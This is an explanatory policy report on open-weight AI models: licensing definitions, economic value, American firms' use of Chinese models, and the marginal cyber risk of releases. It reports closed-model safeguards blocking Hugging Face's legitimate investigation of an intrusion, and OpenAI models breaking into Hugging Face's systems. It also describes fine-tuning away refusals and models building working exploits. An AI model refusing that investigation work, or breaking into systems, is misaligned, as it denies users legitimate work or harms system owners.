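# How US Policy Can Support Open-Source AI and Manage the Risks of Open-Weight Models

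## What is an open-weight model, and what changes when one is released?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT are closed because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on servers they control, and customers can only send requests. Many American policymakers want American companies to publish capable open-weight models, but they also want to limit misuse. These goals conflict because a developer can't take back weights once they are public and has little control over how people use them.

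### Weights, training, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a long calculation that predicts the next word or piece of a word. The text of a request is converted into numbers, which the model multiplies and adds through many layers. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the file at about 5.6 terabytes. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, the file is too big for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards, so people can download the model but generally can't run it at home.

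Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, a program adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of pieces. This is expensive even for small models. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, reports in *Introducing Olmicro* that training a model with only 2.7 billion parameters took about a week on 16 machines, each with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it without paying to develop it.

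Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change its skills or behaviour. It costs very little compared with the original training. According to the newsletter aicentral (*What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, June 2026), common methods can adapt a general-purpose model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip, though the largest models need much more hardware. A law firm can use fine-tuning to improve a model's drafting, and someone else can use it to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

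Keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects its abilities, because a competitor can train its own model on the first model's outputs to gain some of them. This technique, called distillation, can be tried on a closed model through ordinary paid access. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* (July 2026) that Anthropic and US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

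### From closed to fully open

Developers can choose among many degrees of access. Bengio and colleagues list seven, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full publication. The main categories for policy are closed, open-weight and fully open.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a current closed model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight one. Since 4 November 2026, anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro's weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A fully open release adds the training code and either the training data or a full account of it. Ai2 released Olmicro this way on 30 November 2026, publishing five models, their training data and code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights taken during training). Fully open models can be larger. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM released the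 K2 Horizon family, which has up to 375 billion parameters, with its data and code in September 2026, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest K2 Horizon model is less than a seventh of the size of K3.1 Pro.

Two organisations have tried to draw the lines precisely. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI built on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. For those freedoms to be real, the definition requires three things from the developer:

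- the parameters;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition applies the same test to weights on their own, so a download of weights alone never counts as open source. It does not require developers to release every raw dataset, because they cannot lawfully share some of them. A medical model trained on patient records could still qualify if its developer described those records fully.

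The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, sorts releases into classes instead. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the foundation's AI arm, LF AI & Data, ranks them from Class III, the entry level, to Class I, the most open. The Open Source Initiative describes its own requirements as a threshold within those classes. A component-by-component comparison places that threshold somewhere between Class II and Class I.

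| What the developer publishes | Class III (Open Model) | Class II (Open Tooling) | Class I (Open Science) | Open Source Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and model architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code for training and running the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code for processing the training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account of the training data | Summary | Summary | Summary | Full description |
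| Training data itself | No | No | Yes | A list of what others can obtain, and where |

Both schemes also depend on the licence, the legal terms on which people may use the files. The standard Apache 2.0 and MIT software licences let anyone use, change and resell the material under very light conditions. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss carry Apache 2.0, and the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5 under MIT, according to aicentral's June 2026 count. Other developers write their own terms. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro permits use, modification and redistribution but sets two commercial conditions, according to *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* in the Spanish-language newspaper Metro Libre. A company that sells access to the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more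 than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

The Linux Foundation's scheme accepts only licences that allow unrestricted use. On that reading, K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable models anyone can download, would not qualify even for Class III.

### Why the name matters once a law uses it

Policy debate mostly ignores these distinctions. In August 2026, while Washington was arguing about open-weight models, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of supporting American "open-source AI", according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Companies use the term the same way. Jason Warner, who helps run the open-weight developer Poolside, described the demand for American "open-source" AI in Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Part of this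 is habit carried over from software, where publishing the code gives people most of what they want. Another part is "open-washing", which *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) lists among the field's problems. Developers who do this call their releases open source even though the licences do not meet the open-source standard. The slides of the OSPO Alliance (2025) name Llama, Mixtral and Granite as well-known commercial models that fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Ai2's earlier OLMo models do meet.

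Using "open source" loosely does little harm in conversation, but in a statute the term's meaning determines which models receive a benefit. Suppose Congress exempted "open-source models" from a reporting duty. If courts used the Open Source Initiative's definition, Olmicro should qualify, but gpt-oss would not, because OpenAI published neither its training data nor its training code. If a standard open-source licence were enough, gpt-oss would qualify and K3.1 Pro would not. If the exemption covered every model with downloadable weights, all three would qualify. The EU AI Act already has exemptions for models under a "free and open source licence", and Osborne was still asking in September 2025 which licences meet that test. According to The Straits Times, the White House told leading AI companies in August 2026 that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, so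 in that case the benefit depends on whether a model's weights are available.

The right definition probably depends on the purpose of the rule. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that risk depends mainly on access to weights, because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Someone who wants to misuse a model has little need for its training data. A rule about misuse should therefore apply to any model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence. A rule that rewards transparency or scientific value has more reason to require code and data as well.

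### What a developer loses on release

A closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. Every request passes through those computers, which lets the developer control the model after launch.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses it. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, it strictly limited the release. Open-weight developers can also limit access before they publish the weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped to write, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, and it is available to hobbyists, companies,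 criminals and governments alike.

The developer of a closed model can also monitor how customers use it. It can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close an account that keeps asking for help with malware. When other people run published weights on their own machines, the developer can't see their requests, trace an incident back to a user or cut off access. Tse and colleagues point out that a closed service can label every image it generates with a hidden mark, but a person running a private copy can leave the mark out or remove it.

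Releasing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. If someone finds a way past a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the filters or the model, and every customer gets the fix at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and those who liked the flaw will keep the old one. They can also fine-tune the new version to remove its safeguards.

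Finally, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fable 5 was back in use by July. One company could carry out the order and later restore access, but nobody could do the same for K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies stay on private disks and people can post them again elsewhere. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but can't reverse the release.

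Some control remains after release. Moonshot still sells access to Kimi through its own service, where it keeps all the controls just described. Because the file is several terabytes, many users also turn to commercial hosts. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) explains that once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. Those hosts could monitor their customers' accounts, so some of the control passes to them, though a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or buy hardware. The licence also still applies, but it is a weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama was used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this.

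Developers don't have complete control over closed models either. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, and Tse and colleagues observe that customers can override safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed providers sell. Unlike with an open-weight model, though, the developer can still act after a failure.

### What users gain

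Users gain much of what the developer gives up. The first benefit is privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to an outside company. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* (2026) reports that the telecoms company AT&T gives greater control over its data as one reason for using open models. Users can also work without interruption from a provider's filters. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face staff used Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but the safeguards on those models blocked much of the work because studying an attack looked like launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the staff then made progress with a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own infrastructure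 so that the sensitive evidence never left it.

Users can also adapt the model by fine-tuning it, for example for medical note-taking or for a minority language that no large company serves. Smaller open models can run inside a vehicle or a rescue drone, where a connection to a distant server would be too slow or might fail.

People who download an open-weight model also get a version that nobody else can change or retire. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models from its programming interface, and aicentral noted that every application built on them had to move to another model or break. A company with its own copy decides when to upgrade. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, which a closed service does not guarantee.

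What developers and governments learn about a model before release matters because they can correct so little afterward. Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities and tests their safeguards.

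A hospital that wants a model no supplier can alter downloads the same file as a criminal who wants to avoid a supplier's monitoring. How much the criminal gains depends on the model and on what other tools already offer. Tests can help a developer decide whether to release the weights, but after release, no licence term or later update can stop criminals from using the model while preserving its benefits for others.

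## What do open models give the US economy, and who supplies them now?

Open models give American companies cheaper AI and more control over how they use it. Most of the open models they choose come from China. American developers released several stronger ones in the second half of 2026, but on 3 December the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was still about three months behind the best Chinese model. Nobody has a good estimate of the total benefit to the US economy. The evidence of a benefit comes from studies of open-source software, price comparisons and companies' accounts of their choices.

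### What economists have estimated

Supporters of open models often cite the benefits of open-source software, which programmers publish for anyone to use and change. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, such software lowered costs and gave American engineers a common base to build on. The signers want open-weight models to do the same for AI.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what that software is worth. It uses the number of lines of code in widely used packages to estimate the labour cost of rewriting them. Writing every package once would cost about $4 billion. If open-source software did not exist and each company had to write its own replacement for every package it used, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion. The larger figure is an upper bound, because in practice a vendor would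 write a package once and sell it to thousands of customers, and some companies would do without.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to AI. An ordinary program costs almost nothing to run, but a large model needs expensive chips for every request. Users who download a model for free therefore avoid paying the developer's profit margin but still have to pay for computing.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates how much customers would save by leaving a closed model whenever a cheaper open one scored at least as well on standard tests. It uses prices and usage from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there (the pieces of text providers bill for) and cost about six times as much as open ones. Switching would cut the average price by more than 70%. In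 an estimated world market of $35 billion, that would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025.

This calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that two models with equal scores do a customer's job equally well, that switching is free, and that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else. Many customers who keep paying six times as much are probably paying for reliability or support that the tests don't measure, though some may be careless. On the other hand, the figure omits what people already save by using open models.

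### Lower prices and other gains

A closed model's developer alone sets its price. Companies that host an open model compete with each other, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

The price of output as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has fallen from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which summarises a July 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla gives open models much of the credit, saying that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced rivals to cut prices within a few months in 2024. The timing is consistent with that, but chips and training methods improved over the same years and would have lowered prices anyway. Mozilla also campaigns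 for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says the cost of a task drops steeply once an open model with a permissive licence can do it. He still pays for the best closed models because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

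Prices don't capture some of the gains from open models, because no company would have sold the product. Examples in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. American companies gain in similar ways when they build products around a model. Brookings notes that a closed developer will make only a few "harnesses", the software that gives a model tools and steers its work, while anyone can make one for an open model. Security gains are harder to measure, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in is a striking but single example.

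### Why three American companies chose Chinese models

The most detailed evidence on adoption comes from an investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees began on 29 April 2026 by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash in July and published their findings on 20 November.

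The House Committee on Homeland Security describes the method in the report's foreword. The committees requested documents from the three companies, received briefings from them, and reviewed their written answers and internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. The committees chose case studies of companies that had already adopted Chinese models, so the findings can explain why companies adopt them but not how many do. The two Republican chairmen already believed in the danger they set out to examine, which makes their concessions about the models' usefulness more persuasive.

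Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent launched in 2025, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap", according to Jones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reported that Airbnb told the committees closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility".

Anysphere went further and built its own model from a Chinese one. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model that it said performed about as well as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It later disclosed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fine-tuning a strong open model had let a fairly small company compete with its own suppliers. Mint reported in November that Anysphere had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere also has an in-house alternative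 now, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

DoorDash's code review system sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this arrangement performed better and cost less than its earlier one, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash also told the congressional committees that it treats all of Kimi's output as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files.

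All three companies said that they chose on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access from a provider. That is a maximum, and other comparisons give very different ratios:

- On 1 September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index, by Mozilla's count.
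- Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarised a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about four cents per task on some tests, less than a fortieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.8, as Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reported.

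Price per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In one set of tests, Inkling Small, an American open model, averaged 24,000 output tokens per task while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 45,000, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. At equal token prices, the DeepSeek model's output would cost nearly twice as much. The committees did not assess what companies spend to run a model on their own machines. That cost depends on how fully they use their chips.

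The committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at "the price and performance the market demands", which fairly described the choice the three companies had faced. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* had similarly found that none of that year's American releases matched the top Chinese ones. But the committees' finding was soon out of date, as Amazon released Ergo eleven days after they published it.

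### How much Americans use open models

The figures on usage look dramatic, and they disagree.

| What was counted | When | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tokens on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese | Uren |
| Business tokens on OpenRouter | Early 2025 to July 2026 | Chinese models rose from 4.5% to 63% | @IT |
| Spending on models through OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 96% went to closed providers | Tom's Hardware |
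| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% Chinese models, 36.5% American | Manhattan Institute |
| Large enterprises | July 2026 report | 73% had adopted closed AI, 57% open | Business Standard |

OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of open models in the whole economy. Its customers are developers who compare models and switch easily, while a bank or an insurer is more likely to sign a contract directly with a closed provider. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because customers give them bulk work they would not send to expensive ones. Business Standard notes that open models lead on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests.

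The same figures also miss much open-model use. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing through OpenRouter, and the committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the spread of Chinese models for this reason. Large cloud companies also sell access to Chinese models. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). A count of requests for Kimi would also leave out programmers who used its descendant Composer 2, possibly without knowing it was based on Kimi.

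Downloads are also a poor measure of use. One download can serve millions of customers, and an automated test can download the same file every night without serving anyone. Together, the figures can't establish a precise national market share, but they suggest that Chinese open models have become common in American software development while closed models still earn most of the money.

### American open models at the end of 2026

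American companies released many open models in 2025, most of them small. Larger ones followed in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and the startup Reflection AI both publish weights as their main strategy. Meta initially kept its Muse Spark model closed, then released an open version in October.

| Developer and model | Weights published | Licence |
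|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Google, Gemma 4 | By June 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling Small | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Meta's own, with commercial limits |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 16 October 2026 | Apache 2.0, as planned before release |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | Apache 2.0, as planned before release |
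| Ai2, Olmicro | 30 November 2026 | Fully open release, with data and code |
| Amazon, Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Free licence with an acceptable use policy |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | By December 2026 | OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models, covers some Nvidia models |

The newer models differ widely in ability. Amazon (2026) compared them on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks, Inkling 2 Small 67.3%, Muse Spark Open 56.6%, Beam 42.0% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7%. Among the Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% and GLM-5.3 solved 69.5%. When Reflection announced Beam, it compared the model with GLM-5.2, which was already several months old, and said Beam needed a quarter to a third as much computing to reach similar reasoning scores. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) cautions that this estimate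 leaves out several costs of serving a model.

Ergo is the first American model in the group that plausibly addresses the committees' complaint about price. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for it. Amazon tested Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved more of the tasks and cost an average of $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for Kimi. But Kimi led on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported. Outside developers have had Ergo for only a few days, so their costs may differ.

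Licence terms also matter to buyers. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carried the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open require any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. But the leading Chinese developers' terms are no longer uniformly more permissive. Moonshot set a similar threshold for K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, though it releases the small one under Apache 2.0.

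### Why companies release or withhold weights

A company that gives away an expensive model usually sells something else that the free model makes more valuable. According to @IT's summary of RedMonk's analysis, Nvidia wants to sell chips, IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, and Google and Alibaba hope to draw users to their clouds. Google and Meta can also fund model development with advertising revenue.

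Amazon fits the same pattern. In 2025 the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, said that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often lack a clear business model. A year later Amazon published one itself, called Ergo. According to Anews, Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on advanced AI, said customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure about the security and regulation of foreign ones and their continued access to them. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo even though it charges nothing for the weights.

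OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position because their models are their main product. RedMonk notes that they have to justify valuations close to $1 trillion. If they released a current model for free, other hosts could immediately undercut them. The Manhattan Institute says the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors would distil them. Anthropic also argues that open-weight models lack adequate protection against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Its commercial interest in that argument doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

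Startups that rely on open weights have the weakest finances. Reflection, one such startup, sells to businesses and governments and has joined an American-backed project to build AI in South Korea, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. Investors have put far less money into these startups than into OpenAI and Anthropic. American supply therefore depends heavily on a few large firms whose reasons for releasing open models could change. Meta has already switched from open to closed models and partly back, and OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss.

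### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open model is about three months behind the best closed models, according to the most recent estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Another open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

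The gap changes with every release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and then grew daily. The average lag is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to a public test but not to questions they have never seen. Amazon's results fit that explanation. On the public DeepSWE test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable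 72.6. Long tasks are also harder, so keeping the test private probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

These comparisons can't include stronger models that closed labs may have but haven't released. Most companies also can't run the largest open models on their own machines. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3. In its September count, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below. But small models are improving fast. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on one high-end chip, scored within a point of GLM-5.2, a model nearly 28 times its size.

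### Do the benefits require a model near the frontier?

Most of these uses don't need the best model. A cassava app needs a model small enough to run on a phone, and DoorDash saved money by giving its simpler work to a model well short of the best. RedMonk argues that what matters is whether a model is good enough for practical work. It uses the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough benchmark for that and judges that open models reached it between April and July 2026.

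In Amazon's comparison, the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the open models Beam, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.9, 86.2 and 89.0. Among closed models, Fable 5.2 scored 84.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.8. A company with this kind of work would gain little from using a frontier closed model. The gain would be large for a company that wants an agent to work alone on a very long software project. On Amazon's longest tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5. That beat the previous generation of closed models, but the three current ones scored between 44.9 and 72.6.

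Three benefits seem to depend on open models staying fairly close to the leading labs' models. The first is price pressure on those labs, which can charge what they like for tasks that only their models can do. The second is security work against capable attackers, as when Hugging Face needed a model strong enough to reconstruct an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The third is the chance to fine-tune an open model into a competing product, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, because fine-tuning a weak model rarely produces a strong one.

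American developers also have to compete with Chinese models. A free American model that was good enough in isolation would still lose customers to a better Chinese one that was also free. But some buyers can't use Chinese models at all. In 2025, Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations ruled out Qwen for compliance or branding reasons. These buyers could benefit from an American model several months behind the frontier, if it were cheap to run and its developer kept releasing new versions.

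## How much risk does releasing a capable model add?

Capable open-weight models add to the risk of cyberattacks, though nobody has measured by how much. In most tests during 2026, the best open models performed roughly as well as the best closed ones had four to seven months earlier, and their built-in refusals rarely hindered attackers. Real incidents are harder to interpret. Someone used two open-weight models against South Korean banks in the autumn, but that person also used a closed model and probably reached one of the open ones through a reseller. The public evidence on biological weapons comes from tests. Sexual images of children are the clearest case of actual harm, and offenders can make them with models far weaker than those US policymakers are debating.

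### How the marginal-risk test works

Policymakers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little if criminals can already download a hundred others that do the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. Condensed, it has four steps:

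1. Name the threat precisely: who would misuse the model, for what, and against whom.
2. Work out what that person could do without it, using closed services, older open models, search engines and ordinary criminal tools.
3. Check how well existing defences cope, and whether they would still cope if the attack became cheaper or more common.
4. Estimate the added harm, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, and say how uncertain the estimate is.

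One example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Suppose a small criminal gang wants to use a newly disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser to attack people who haven't updated it yet. The gang needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a victim's computer, and writing one normally takes an expert.

Without GLM-5.3, the gang's best free option would have been Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports K3's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. K3 made partial progress on some of them but never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code. The most capable American models produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, but the testers had switched off safeguards that stay on for the public.

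Chrome installs most updates automatically, so the gang would have to move quickly. Its victims would mostly be people and companies that update late.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, or about one in eight. Anthropic also gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

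The release therefore gave the gang an ability that it probably couldn't have downloaded a month earlier. The number of extra victims is unknown, because it depends on how many such gangs exist and how fast people update their software. A gang that breaks in with stolen passwords would gain much less from the release.

### Small increases can add up

The main objection to the test is that it can approve a series of releases that together add a dangerous amount of risk, because the increase from each one may seem tolerable. If each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, though no developer caused more than a small part of the rise. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the same model can seem much less risky in December than it would have in January.

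Something like this happened in 2026. UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2, from June, at 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3, from July, at 32%. A defender of K3 could fairly have called that a modest increase. GLM-5.3 followed a month later and, according to its Hugging Face page, more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. By November, Moonshot was reporting ExploitBench scores of 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to IT之家. Developers and government testers use different set-ups, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the baseline rose a long way in five months.

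Defenders of the test reply that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users. This is a good argument for a single developer, but it is weaker when every developer uses it, because each release then becomes part of the baseline used to justify the next.

It also doesn't settle the matter for Congress, whose rules cover many releases and which should compare what would happen with and without a rule. An American rule still wouldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing. An American model that only matches the best Chinese open model probably adds little risk under either comparison, and the first open model to reach a new level of capability adds the most. Testers could show how risk accumulates across releases by reporting how each new model compares with the best open model already available and with the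 best one from a fixed earlier date.

An assessment at release can also miss what others later do with the weights. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. In principle, anyone with enough chips, data and skill could have produced similar gains from GLM-5.2's public weights. Few criminals have those resources, but governments do. Z.ai also wrote that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, which suggests that developers can't reliably forecast such gains. The growth was at least partly intended, though, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

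### UK AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed public comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. The institute tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and matched each to a closed model that had performed about as well. It measured how far each open model lagged by the time between the two models' release dates.

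The first part used 70 short tasks, such as attacking a web application, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. UK AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
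| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

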